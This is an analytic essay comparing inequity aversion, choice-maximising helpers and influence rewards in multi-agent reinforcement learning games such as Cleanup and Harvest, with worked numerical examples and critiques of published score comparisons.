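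Agents with reputations earned more than 110 apples each per episode, compared with about 50 for ordinary learners. When gossip reached everyone, returns were highest but less equal, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation was a target everywhere. Wu and Silva assume that gossip is truthful, but a defector that could lie could get others to aim their beams at a different agent.

Wu and Silva, unlike Chiva Gil, add an agent's own reputation to its reward, which makes their results weaker evidence for reciprocity. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Defecting gains 1 point per round, whatever the others do. But an agent that always cooperates approaches a reputation of 1, and one that always exploits cooperators approaches −1, a difference of 2 points per round. Cooperating would therefore earn more reward even if no agent treated well-regarded agents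 any better. The experiments don't include agents that see reputations without being rewarded for them, which would separate the effect of reciprocity from that of the reputation reward.

Hughes and colleagues also reward reputation in their 2025 model of people playing Cleanup. The model has the same form as inequity aversion, but agents compare how much they have cleaned instead of how much they have earned:

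−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The weight α lies between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent strongly dislikes cleaning less than average and mildly dislikes cleaning more. Comparing cleaning avoids treating a cleaner as greedy when it finally eats. But the agents must be able to see each other's cleaning, and the designer has to specify cleaning as the contribution to compare.

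The human experiment had 120 participants. For seven episodes, each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much each had cleaned. For another seven, the other players all looked alike and their contributions were hidden. People cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable, and so did the artificial agents. Both groups also took turns cleaning the river instead of dividing it into territories. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn, because apples soon become scarce after a cleaner leaves.

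They argue that inequity aversion, niceness matching and the influence reward would not predict the effect of anonymity, since none of them depends on who did what. But their own formula doesn't depend on that either, since it uses only the group's average. They model anonymity by giving agents very noisy information about contributions. Similar noise in the rewards that inequity-averse agents observe might well disrupt their cooperation too.

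The model was not tested with a steady defector, but the weights suggest that the others would tolerate one. If four agents each clean one step in ten, their smoothed contributions settle at about 3.3, and a defector lowers the average to about 2.7. Each cleaner then loses about 0.12 points per step for doing more than average, whereas one that stopped cleaning would lose between 4.8 and 6 for falling behind the other three. Concern for reputation would therefore keep the four cleaning while the defector ate apples.

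## What each motive needs to know, worked through on one example

The three motives depend on different information and assumptions about other agents. The table describes the original experiments of 2018, 2019 and 2022.

| | Inequity aversion | Choice-maximising helper | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent must observe | every agent's recent rewards | how the leader's state changes over time, or the leader's policy | the others' policies, or only their actions if it has a model of other agents |
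| Does it keep its own extrinsic reward? | yes | no | yes, except for the message policy in Cleanup |
| What it assumes about the others' rationality | nothing | the leader takes better actions more often, but not always | nothing for actions; for messages, that listeners follow only those that earn them reward |
| May the others be learning? | yes, all agents learn at once | usually not, because the leader's policy is fixed | yes, all agents learn at once |
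| Does it distinguish help from harm? | partly: guilt favours helping poorer agents, and envy favours harming richer ones | yes, if more choice is good for the leader | no |
| Whose situation counts | everyone's | the leader's | that of every agent it can influence |

Relaxing one of these requirements can introduce another. Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimate one another's rewards instead of seeing them, but during training each agent receives everything the others observe and do. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper didn't need the leader's policy on the door and dead-end grids. It recorded how often one state followed another and used this record to predict the leader's next steps, assuming that it would itself stay still. Such a helper can only judge situations it has already seen. If it has never opened a particular box, it has no record of what a prisoner could do outside, so it has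 to open the box by chance before it can learn to open it on purpose.

The choice-maximising helper has no apples of its own to weigh against its motive. Apart from that motive, its only reward signal was a small penalty for leaving the playing area in the tag game.

Inequity aversion requires no assumption about how rational the others are, but guilty agents depend on their partners' goodwill. Envious agents depend on it less because they can fine the others.

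*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* points out that an agent can maximise either its own empowerment or another agent's, and that the influence reward doesn't allow this choice. In one of its simulations, an elastic tendon connects two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum could swing upright in conditions where it had failed to when both agents were self-interested.

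Serving one agent can harm the others. In the same paper's simulated flock of 100, all but one of the agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained, but the others ended up all moving in the same direction and lost much of their freedom to steer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that a helper can also disempower bystanders, especially where it controls a bottleneck.

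### An agent in a box

Jaques and colleagues built a small environment to check that the influence reward worked as intended. One agent sits in a closed box. The other can open the box with a special action or eat the apples outside, which never run out. After training, ordinary agents opened the box in 0% of runs and influence-rewarded agents in 88%, usually within the first few steps. In the plotted run, the influencer opened the box on the second step, and its influence reward spiked then.

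The test confirms that the influence reward can lead an agent to help without anyone specifying the helpful act. But the environment made helping easy. The most influential action available was also helpful, and there was always enough food, so the freed agent didn't compete for it.

Nobody has reported testing guilt or choice in this box. The closest experiment is the door grid, where the choice-maximising helper had to stay on a switch to keep the door open. Its success depended on its discount factor as well as its horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, and the helper was more likely to open the door at 0.7. At 0.1, a reward three steps away counts for a thousandth of an immediate one.

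### The box in numbers

The numbers from here on are illustrations, not results. The free agent eats one apple per step. Opening the box takes one step, so the free agent misses one apple. The prisoner eats nothing until it gets out, and then also eats one apple per step.

| Motive | Box stays shut | Box opens | How long the difference lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.5 points per step | 1 point per step, once both have been eating for a while | every step |
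| Choice | 1 state within two steps | 13 states within two steps | every step |
| Influence | about 0.01 nats | about 0.88 nats | one step |

**Guilt.** If a trace keeps 0.9 of its value per step, an agent that eats one apple per step has a trace of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The free agent is therefore 10 ahead of the prisoner, and with a guilt weight of 0.05 it loses 0.5 of each point it earns. Opening the box lowers its total reward at first, because it misses an apple and its lead takes time to fade, but after six more steps the total is higher than if it had left the box shut.

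Guilt gives the free agent a reason to open the box only because it has apples and the other agent has none. If neither had any, both traces would be zero and the free agent would have no reason to open it.

Mohamed and colleagues ran into this problem in a game called Escape Room. With five agents, at least three have to pull a lever in the same step to let the others out, and each of the three or more who pull it loses 1 point. A door then opens, and every agent standing at it earns 10 points. The highest possible total is 17 points, with three agents at the lever and two at the door.

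Ordinary learners never learned to pull the lever. Inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards had no inequality to react to, because nobody had reached the open door. With the look-ahead that had helped in Cleanup, they started pulling the lever and reached the highest total reward. But the same agents gave up reward to pull the lever in every episode, so rewards within the group were still very unequal.

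**Choice.** A prisoner in a single cell can reach only that cell. If the walls disappear, leaving an open grid, it can reach 13 cells within two steps: its own, 4 one step away and 8 two steps away. The helper doesn't collect apples, so it loses nothing by opening the box.

Immediate choice fails even in this simple case if the helper calculates it from the prisoner's policy. A prisoner whose actions are all useless has the highest possible score, like the leader in an empty room, so the helper would keep the prisoner inside.

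**Influence.** Suppose the prisoner heads out with probability 0.9 if the box has just opened and 0.2 otherwise, and the free agent opens the box one time in ten. The prisoner's average probability of heading out is then 0.27. The free agent's reward is the divergence from this average, which is about 0.88 nats if it opens the box and 0.01 if it doesn't. It can earn the larger reward only once, because it can't open a box that is already open.

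The influence reward needs a weight of at least 1.15 to make up for the lost apple. Of the two weights that worked best for agents with a model of other agents, only the one for Harvest is high enough. A lower weight might be enough if the free agent could keep influencing the prisoner outside.

The influence reward also shrinks as the agent opens the box more often. It falls to 0.29 nats if the agent opens the box half the time, and to 0.02 nats if it does so nine times in ten. This may be why the trained agents still left the box shut in 12% of runs.

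### Where the motives disagree

In the following cases, the guilt weight is still 0.05 and the helper still counts the states within two steps. The influence reward has a weight of 2.5, which is enough for the agent to open the original box.

| Change to the example | Guilt | Choice | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prisoner is richer | keeps the box shut | opens it | opens it |
| There are 100 apples and no more will grow | undecided | opens it | keeps it shut |
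| There is a predator outside | keeps it shut | opens it | opens it if the prisoner doesn't know |
| The prisoner wants to stay | leaves the prisoner alone | keeps the prisoner out if it can | leaves the prisoner alone |
| The free agent can shut the door again | leaves it open | leaves it open | keeps opening and shutting it |

### A richer prisoner

Suppose a tree inside the box gives the prisoner two apples per step, and the prisoner could get three per step outside. The prisoner's trace is 20 and the free agent's is 10, so the free agent has no guilt. It would lose an apple by opening the box and gain nothing, so it keeps the box shut, even though the prisoner would get an extra apple on every later step. An envious agent would have another reason to keep it shut, because letting the prisoner out would widen the gap between their traces from 10 to 20.

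Inequity aversion goes wrong here because low income is the only sign it uses that an agent needs help. A reward trace records what the prisoner has earned but not what it could earn if it were free. The other two motives don't depend on income, so they still give an agent a reason to open the box.

The result also depends on how the free agent measures income. If the prisoner gets an apple only every other step but values each apple at 2 points, its true trace averages 10. This matches the free agent's trace, so the free agent feels almost no guilt. But a free agent that estimates the prisoner's rewards from its own experience would value those apples at 1 point each. It would put the prisoner's trace at about 5, feel guilty and open the box.

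Mohamed and colleagues tested a similar difference in Cleanup by making an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents. The agents that estimated rewards divided the returns more evenly than those that saw the true rewards. Their poorest member was also better off, and their collective return was similar. But no method took account of how much each agent valued apples. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, and so earned about twice as much.

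### Apples that run out

Now suppose there are 100 apples and no more will grow. The free agent can eat all 100 alone, or open the box at the start and eat 50. Each apple it eats alone adds to its lead for many steps, and the resulting guilt adds up to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points per apple. Ignoring discounting, eating all 100 is therefore worth 100 − 50 = 50 points, the same as eating 50 without guilt.

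The agent would open the box with a guilt weight of 0.06 but not with 0.04. When apples never ran out, a much smaller weight would have been enough in the long run, because the agent gave up only one apple by opening the box. A designer who chose the weight in that setting could therefore get very different behaviour when food was scarce.

The influence-rewarded agent would have to give up 50 apples for a single reward worth about 2.2, so it keeps the box shut. It would open the box only if the weight on the influence reward were at least about 57, whereas the highest weight among the best settings of 2019 was 4.8. The reward is too small because it doesn't depend on how long the prisoner benefits from being free.

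The choice-maximising helper opens the box because it counts cells, not apples. If the supply is fixed, this only changes how the apples are shared. In an orchard like the one in Harvest, it could do more damage, since an extra harvester can cause a collapse. Jaques and colleagues left out the Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had very high collective returns because one fewer agent was exploiting the orchard. Judged by collective return, keeping a prisoner in a box would also look like a success.

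The best solution in such an orchard would be to open the box and have both agents harvest slowly, but none of the motives specifically rewards this. Any equal division satisfies the guilt term, even if both agents get nothing. A choice-maximising helper could take the apples into account if its description of the world included them and its horizon reached the collapse. In the resource-sharing test of Franzmeyer and colleagues, the state recorded which resources each consumer had, so counting states did take resources into account.

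### Danger outside

Suppose a predator outside ignores the free agent but catches the prisoner once every five steps on average. The prisoner loses 10 points per capture, the penalty used in the tag game. It then earns 1 point per step from apples and loses 2 to the predator, so its trace settles around −10 and the free agent's lead grows to 20. Guilt now cancels the full value of the free agent's apples, leaving the free agent with 0 points per step, compared with 0.5 when the box was shut.

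A guilty agent therefore correctly learns to keep the box shut. But it learns this only by letting the predator catch the prisoner repeatedly during training, which would be unacceptable if the prisoner were a person.

The choice-maximising helper errs because it counts all 13 cells the prisoner can still reach, however dangerous they are. If a capture left the prisoner unable to move, entropic choice with a longer horizon could reflect the danger. Immediate choice can also reflect it if the leader has learned to flee. In the tag game, the leader's immediate choice averaged 57% of its maximum when its partners cooperated and 27% when they acted at random. But a prisoner in a box has 100% of the maximum, so a helper using immediate choice would keep the box shut with or without a predator.

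The influence reward depends on what the prisoner knows. If the prisoner doesn't know about the predator, it rushes out as before, and the free agent earns 0.88 nats for putting it in danger. If the prisoner does know, it may shrink back when the box opens. If its probability of heading out falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the free agent still earns 0.13 nats for frightening it, but with a weight of 2.5 this is worth less than an apple.

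### A prisoner that wants to stay

Suppose the prisoner is in a box with a single door and earns 1 point per step inside and nothing outside. A guilty agent that sees the prisoner's true rewards finds no inequality and leaves the prisoner alone. An agent rewarded for influence has no reason to open a door that the prisoner will ignore.

The choice-maximising helper does no harm by opening the door, since the prisoner can stay where it is. But if the prisoner steps outside for a moment, as a Boltzmann agent occasionally will, the helper can harm it by shutting the door behind it. This increases the helper's reward because the prisoner can reach up to 13 cells within two steps when outside, but only 5 when inside the box with the door open. The helper makes the same mistake on the dead-end grid, and a longer horizon reduces it here too.

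A guilty agent that estimates others' rewards from its own experience could also err. If it has only earned points from apples, it sees a prisoner who is content without apples as poor. Opening the door doesn't remove the guilt, because the prisoner stays inside and still eats nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to drive the prisoner out towards the apples.

The Cleanup test by Mohamed and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it changed only how much an apple was worth, not which events the agents found rewarding. They acknowledge that their method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events. As one remedy, they suggest that an agent could use its own rewards as a first estimate of the others' and correct that estimate by watching what they do. If a prisoner stayed in the box with the door open, the agent would then have evidence that the prisoner liked the box.

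### A door that shuts again

Suppose the free agent can open and shut the door while eating, and the prisoner is several steps from the exit. The prisoner heads for the exit with probability 0.9 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is shut. If the free agent opens or shuts the door at random, it earns an average of 0.28 nats per step. In the original example it earned 0.88 nats once, for letting the prisoner out, so opening and shutting the door at random has earned it more after four steps.

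A guilty agent has no reason to shut the door, because its lead shrinks only when the prisoner gets out and eats. A choice-maximising helper has no reason to either, if its horizon is long enough to include the exit, because shutting the door takes options away from the prisoner. The influence reward can reward shutting the door because it counts any change in the prisoner's behaviour, and shutting the door changes that behaviour about as much as opening it does. The experiment by Jaques and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem because the free agent had no way to close the box.

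## Scores side by side, and whether the cooperation lasts

The box example shows which actions each motive favours, but not how well agents learn from it in a larger game. Jaques and colleagues compared inequity aversion with the influence reward in 2019, using Cleanup and Harvest with five agents. The table gives the collective return at the end of training:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
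| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every method with a social motive did better than plain A3C, but no version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in both games. Basic influence earned 43% more than inequity aversion in Harvest and 31% less in Cleanup. Influence with a model of other agents earned 43% more in Cleanup and 22% less in Harvest.

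Inequity aversion is the safer choice for a designer who has to pick a method before seeing the game and cares most about how badly it can do, although it came first in neither game. It reached 70% of the best score in each game. Each influence method scored lower than that in whichever game it did worse, reaching 48% (basic), 42% (messages) and 55% (model of other agents) of the best score.

This conclusion is shaky, because the table doesn't show which kind of inequity aversion earned each score. In the 2018 experiments, guilt worked well in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. If the scores come from guilty agents in one game and envious agents in the other, the row combines two methods, and the designer would still need to know the game before choosing between them.

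Jaques and colleagues' claim that influence-rewarded agents beat the earlier scores of 275 and 750 holds only if one picks a different version for each game. The two versions that won in Harvest compute their reward from the other agents' policy networks, and access to those networks is hardly a weaker requirement than seeing the agents' rewards. The version that needs only to observe the others' actions scored 162 points below inequity aversion in Harvest.

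The table has no row for the choice-maximising helper because Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it in other games. A helper that counts the positions its leader can reach would have no reason to clean the river, since the leader can walk across the orchard whether or not anything grows there.

### Problems with the comparison

Jaques and colleagues reused the inequity-aversion scores from the 2018 work instead of retraining those agents, and the rules may have changed between the two papers. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an agent loses points for using the fining beam only if the beam hits someone, whereas the 2019 paper describes a beam that takes 1 point from the agent each time it fires. If five agents each missed once every 50 steps under the 2019 rule, the group would lose 100 points per 1,000 steps, which is more than the 85-point gap between inequity aversion and basic influence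 in Cleanup. Trained agents may rarely fire, but the two papers don't give enough detail to rule out an effect of this size.

Each influence score also comes from the best setting found in a random search, apparently chosen using the same five runs that produced the score, which inflates the result. If 20 settings were equally good and each five-run average had a standard error of 50 points, the highest-scoring of the 20 would look about 93 points better than it was. The influence methods also had more to tune than plain A3C, including the weight on influence, the number of influencers and how slowly to phase the reward in. Hughes and colleagues also searched for the best weights on envy and guilt, so selection probably inflates both sets of scores, by unknown amounts.

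Comparison with the plain A3C row overstates the effect of the influence reward, because agents that saw or predicted the others' actions did better even without that reward. The table leaves out these agents, whose results appear only as learning curves. Some of the rise from 89 to 392 in Cleanup therefore comes from the prediction network.

Jaques and colleagues left out the Harvest runs with an inactive agent, which lowered the scores. They say the 2018 study also left out such runs. But they don't report how many runs they removed, so some of their averages may come from fewer than five runs.

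Two further checks favour the influence reward over plain A3C and the intermediate agents, though neither includes inequity aversion. In the first, Jaques and colleagues plotted the five best settings for each method rather than just the best, and influence stayed ahead. In the second, they multiplied collective return by equality. A group that earns 400 points scores only 80 if one of its five agents gets them all, because its equality is 0.2, while a group that earns 100 points and shares them evenly scores 100. The influence methods again had the highest final scores.

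Scores from later papers aren't directly comparable with those in the table. For example, *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) trains influence-rewarded agents on 2,000-step Cleanup episodes, in which agents eating at the same rate would earn twice as much as in 1,000-step episodes. It is safer to compare each method with the plain learner in the same paper. With five agents in Cleanup, inequity aversion earned 3.1 times as much as plain A3C in the 2019 table and 3.9 times as much as plain PPO in later experiments by Mohamed and colleagues. These ratios are much closer than the raw scores of 275 and 964.

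### Rewarding agents for the group's total

If the aim is a high collective return, the designer could simply reward agents for it. Jaques and colleagues tested this with the reward

r = own reward + η · (sum of the others' rewards)

and tried values of η from 0 to 2. The best value was 0.85 in both games. At that value an agent gains by giving up an apple whenever the others get at least two more as a result, which removes most of the conflict in Cleanup.

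Collective return rose in both games, but the agents shared it very unequally. In Cleanup, every group the search found that earned more than 20 points in total had at least one member with a return of zero or less.

The formula can make such a result stable. Suppose one agent eats 400 apples and the other four eat none. The eater's reward is 400, and each of the others gets 0.85 × 400 = 340. If all five shared the apples equally, each would get 80 + 0.85 × 320 = 352. An agent with no apples would gain only 12 points from an equal split, which is a weak signal to learn from.

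An agent with a return of zero may be spending its time cleaning or doing nothing. Hughes and colleagues dismiss group rewards because agents may do nothing, which they call the lazy agent problem and say gets worse as groups grow. The 2019 experiment shows that group rewards can still raise collective return, but we can't tell from returns alone how many of the agents with zero return were working.

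*Gossip Agents* recounts a similar trade-off in earlier research on Harvest. Adding altruistic agents raised collective return but lowered equality, because the altruists in effect subsidised what their selfish neighbours ate. With the group reward, the agent that ate all 400 apples has the highest reward of the five, whereas guilt would reduce its reward for being so far ahead.

### Attempts to repeat the results

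A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, casts some doubt on how reliably intrinsic rewards help in these games. It combined curiosity with empowerment, the family that includes the influence reward, and compared several kinds of agent with and without intrinsic motivation in Cleanup and Harvest. It found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic motivation changed the outcome when the learning algorithm was PPO, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest.

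The thesis used no tuning, so its results are weak evidence that the motives don't work. The best weights on influence in the 2019 experiments ranged from 0.146 to 4.825, a factor of 33, and an untuned weight could easily miss the useful range. Mohamed and colleagues made inequity aversion work with PPO in Cleanup after tuning the weights, so PPO itself is probably not the obstacle there.

Fayad and Ibrahim tested the influence reward in two tasks where the agents' interests coincide, so their results are better evidence of its reliability than of its ability to resolve a dilemma. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was about three-quarters of the average score in Push-Box and two-fifths of the average success rate in Secret Room. If the influence reward's scores vary this much in Cleanup and Harvest, averages over five runs could rank methods with close scores in the wrong order.

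Some later papers test only one of the two motives. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, by Altmann, Phan and colleagues, includes inequity aversion, and *PIMAEX*, by Kölle and colleagues, includes influence. The two papers use different games and rules, so combining their results would not show which motive is better.

### Unfamiliar partners and selfish newcomers

The agents in the 2019 table played with the partners they had trained with, so a high score could reflect habits that suit those particular partners. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents trained on group rewards overfit to one another in this way. They expect individual motives such as guilt to avoid the problem, but their experiments don't test agents with unfamiliar partners.

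Whether the cooperation lasts depends heavily on whether the agents keep learning. An intrinsic reward changes an agent's policy during training. Once training stops, an agent trained with a guilt penalty no longer adjusts its behaviour in response to that penalty, and how it treats a stranger depends on what its network has learned to do in similar situations. The 2018 agents can see everyone's recent earnings, so a fixed policy could still respond to a partner that gets far ahead, but it would respond sensibly only if training had included such partners.

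Cooperation that depends on influence through messages should be especially likely to suffer when partners change, because the symbols have no meaning outside the group that learned them. If one group uses a symbol when its members go to clean and another uses it when they go to eat, an agent that moves between the groups will misread it. The more the agent relied on that symbol in its old group, the worse the mistake will be.

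Signals through movement are less arbitrary, because moving towards an apple indicates an apple in any group. But in the Cleanup run that Jaques and colleagues examined, the signal worked because the influencer stood still when there was nothing to fetch. A new partner that wandered, as the ordinary agents did, would signal apples that weren't there.

Selfish newcomers are a harder test, since they have a reason to exploit whatever the others do. Hughes and colleagues concede that groups of guilty agents are vulnerable to them, but suggest one source of stability. An agent has to learn how to defect, and while it is still bad at defecting it may earn less than it would by cooperating. This could discourage an existing member of the group from switching, but it doesn't protect the group against a newcomer that already knows how to free-ride.

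An envious agent can fine such a newcomer, but fines work only if the target learns from them. Suppose a newcomer with a fixed policy keeps overharvesting, and the envious agent fines it once every 100 steps. Over a 1,000-step episode, the fines reduce the group's score by 510 points, more than two-thirds of the 750 in the table, and the newcomer's behaviour doesn't change.

The influence reward has one advantage here, because it doesn't require every agent to have the same motive. The best basic setting in Harvest had three influencers and two ordinary agents rewarded only for their own apples, and that group earned 1,073. But the ordinary agents had trained alongside the influencers, so the result doesn't show how the group would cope with a selfish agent that joined later.

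Inequity aversion is also vulnerable to dishonesty. If agents rely on one another's reports of what they have earned, a free rider can claim to have earned nothing, and guilty agents would then treat it as poor and have a reason to help it. Altmann and colleagues, whose own method has agents report rewards to their neighbours, conclude that no scheme built on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. Agents that can see who eats an apple don't need such reports, but they have to estimate what the apple is worth.

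### Larger groups

Group size affects guilt in a way that the formula makes easy to calculate. Suppose two agents clean and earn nothing, while everyone else is ahead of them by the same amount L. With N agents, each free rider's guilt penalty is

β · 2L/(N − 1)

which is half of βL in a group of five, a third in a group of seven and less than a fifth in a group of twelve. In the 2018 version of Cleanup, waste appears at a fixed rate however many agents are playing, so a larger group doesn't automatically need more cleaners. The free riders become more numerous and each feels less guilt.

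This may help explain why inequity aversion lost its advantage in Cleanup when Mohamed and colleagues went from five agents to seven. They used the same guilt weight for seven agents as for three, so the weight did not offset the dilution. Increasing it might not have helped, since strong guilt stopped agents from eating.

Envy doesn't shrink in the same way, because a lone cleaner that is behind everyone else by L has a penalty of αL in a group of any size. But more harvesters mean more agents to fine. The evidence from larger Harvest groups is inconsistent, as inequity aversion failed with seven agents in one version of the game and helped with ten in another.

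Jaques and colleagues always used five agents in their influence experiments. They argue that, in theory, influence should also help larger groups, because each agent's learning signal gets noisier as more agents act independently, and influence should reduce that noise by making their actions depend on one another. But the influence reward can also grow with group size, because it adds up an agent's influence on all the others. An agent with eleven others in view can receive nearly three times as much influence reward as one with four, while an apple is still worth one point. An influence weight chosen for five agents could therefore make agents in a larger group neglect the apples.

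Altmann and colleagues base their penalty on the worst-off neighbour instead of the average, so the penalty for exploiting someone stays the same however many satisfied neighbours there are. But a single neighbour can trigger an undeserved penalty by falsely reporting a heavy loss.

### Rewards that change in size

The value of an apple can change while the rules of the game stay the same. Altmann and colleagues give rising demand and worn sensors as examples of causes. They trained agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and with four players, and in Harvest with twelve. Each method had 20 training runs of 4,000 rounds, with ten episodes per round. During training, they multiplied every agent's reward by a factor that rose steadily from 1 to 5, decayed from 1 to about 0.02, climbed in steps from 10, or oscillated and faded towards zero.

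Their own method, DRIVE, swaps the payoffs of exploiter and victim. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. In their Prisoner's Dilemma (R = −1, S = −3, T = 0, P = −2), an agent that exploits a steady cooperator sends 0 and gets the reply −3, so it ends up with −3 and its victim with 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

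DRIVE agents cooperated about as much under the first three schedules as with constant rewards. Under the oscillating schedule, cooperation dipped when rewards were close to zero and then recovered. When rewards changed, inequity-averse agents never did better than plain learners in either version of Coins.

This result says little about inequity aversion in general, because Altmann and colleagues used an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, the values from the 2018 paper. Applying both penalties to their Prisoner's Dilemma gives these payoffs:

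| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −18 |
| Defect | −0.15 | −2 |

Defecting is better in both columns, and the loss from cooperating with a defector has grown from 1 point to 16. The large envy weight makes cooperating riskier, while the guilt weight is too small to make exploiting a cooperator worse than cooperating. Cooperating with a cooperator would be better if the guilt weight were above a third. In two-player Coins, where the average payoffs per step are R = 0.5, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0, it would have to be above a half. These calculations leave out the smoothing of rewards over time, which strengthens both penalties.

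The formula also gives no reason to expect inequity aversion to suffer when all agents' rewards are scaled or shifted equally. If all rewards double, the gaps between agents and the resulting penalties double too. If every reward rises by the same amount, the gaps stay the same. The whole reward, including penalties, therefore changes by the same factor and shift as the extrinsic reward. Altmann and colleagues rescale every agent's returns to a standard mean and spread before each update, which should cancel such a change. They use the same argument to prove that DRIVE is unaffected.

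They nevertheless report that the changes affected inequity aversion in Coins. This might be due to chance or a detail of the implementation, and rewards very close to zero could cause numerical problems under the oscillating schedule. The poor choice of weights explains why inequity-averse agents cooperated so little, but not why rescaling all the rewards together would make a difference.

A change that affects only some agents, however, creates the kind of unequal rewards that Demir and colleagues found so harmful. DRIVE's proof covers only changes that all agents share, so it doesn't solve this problem either.

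The influence reward should be more sensitive to a common change of scale, because influence is measured in nats, which don't change when apples change in value. In Cleanup, the weight that worked best for agents with a model of other agents was 0.62, which makes one apple worth 1.6 nats. If apples become five times as valuable, that rises to 8.1 nats, and influence almost stops mattering. If their value falls to 2% of the original, an agent would give up an apple for about 0.03 nats. Rescaling the returns doesn't help, because the balance between apples and influence within them has already changed.

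Altmann and colleagues did not test the influence reward, but they did test MATE, another method with a bonus of fixed size. MATE agents reward one another with tokens worth 1 point, just enough for cooperation in their original Prisoner's Dilemma. If payoffs were five times as large, the token would have to be worth 5. When rewards changed, cooperation among MATE agents deteriorated in every case except Harvest with steadily increasing rewards, and sometimes fell below that of plain learners. An influence reward with a fixed weight could fail for the same reason. The message policy that worked best in Cleanup is an exception because it learned from influence alone, with no reward from apples.

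A choice-maximising helper collects no apples, but changing the leader's rewards can still affect it by changing the leader's policy. The Boltzmann leader whose best action is worth 3 points more than each of its four other actions has an immediate choice of 0.98 bits. If all rewards double, it picks its best action 99% of the time, and its immediate choice falls to 0.10 bits. The helper would then act as if the leader had lost most of its options, although all of them are still available. Discrete choice would stay the same.

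### When Harvest looks sustainable because agents are missing

The sustainability measure in Harvest rises when the orchard lasts, whether because agents hold back from harvesting or because they keep knocking one another out of the game, as the plain learners described in *Gossip Agents* do.

In the twelve-agent Harvest tests of DRIVE, a hit puts an agent in time-out for 25 of the episode's 250 steps. Altmann and colleagues use sustainability as their main measure of cooperation, but they also report peace, the average number of agents not in time-out. MATE scored higher on peace than DRIVE under every reward schedule except the one that rose in steps, even where MATE's sustainability was lower. Some of DRIVE's sustainability may therefore come from agents putting one another in time-out.

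The fining beam in the 2018 and 2019 experiments can't remove anyone, so those scores don't have this problem. But a motive could still produce a high collective return by discouraging one agent from eating. Jaques and colleagues would have kept the run unless that agent stopped eating completely. Only the agents' individual returns would show that one of them was eating little.
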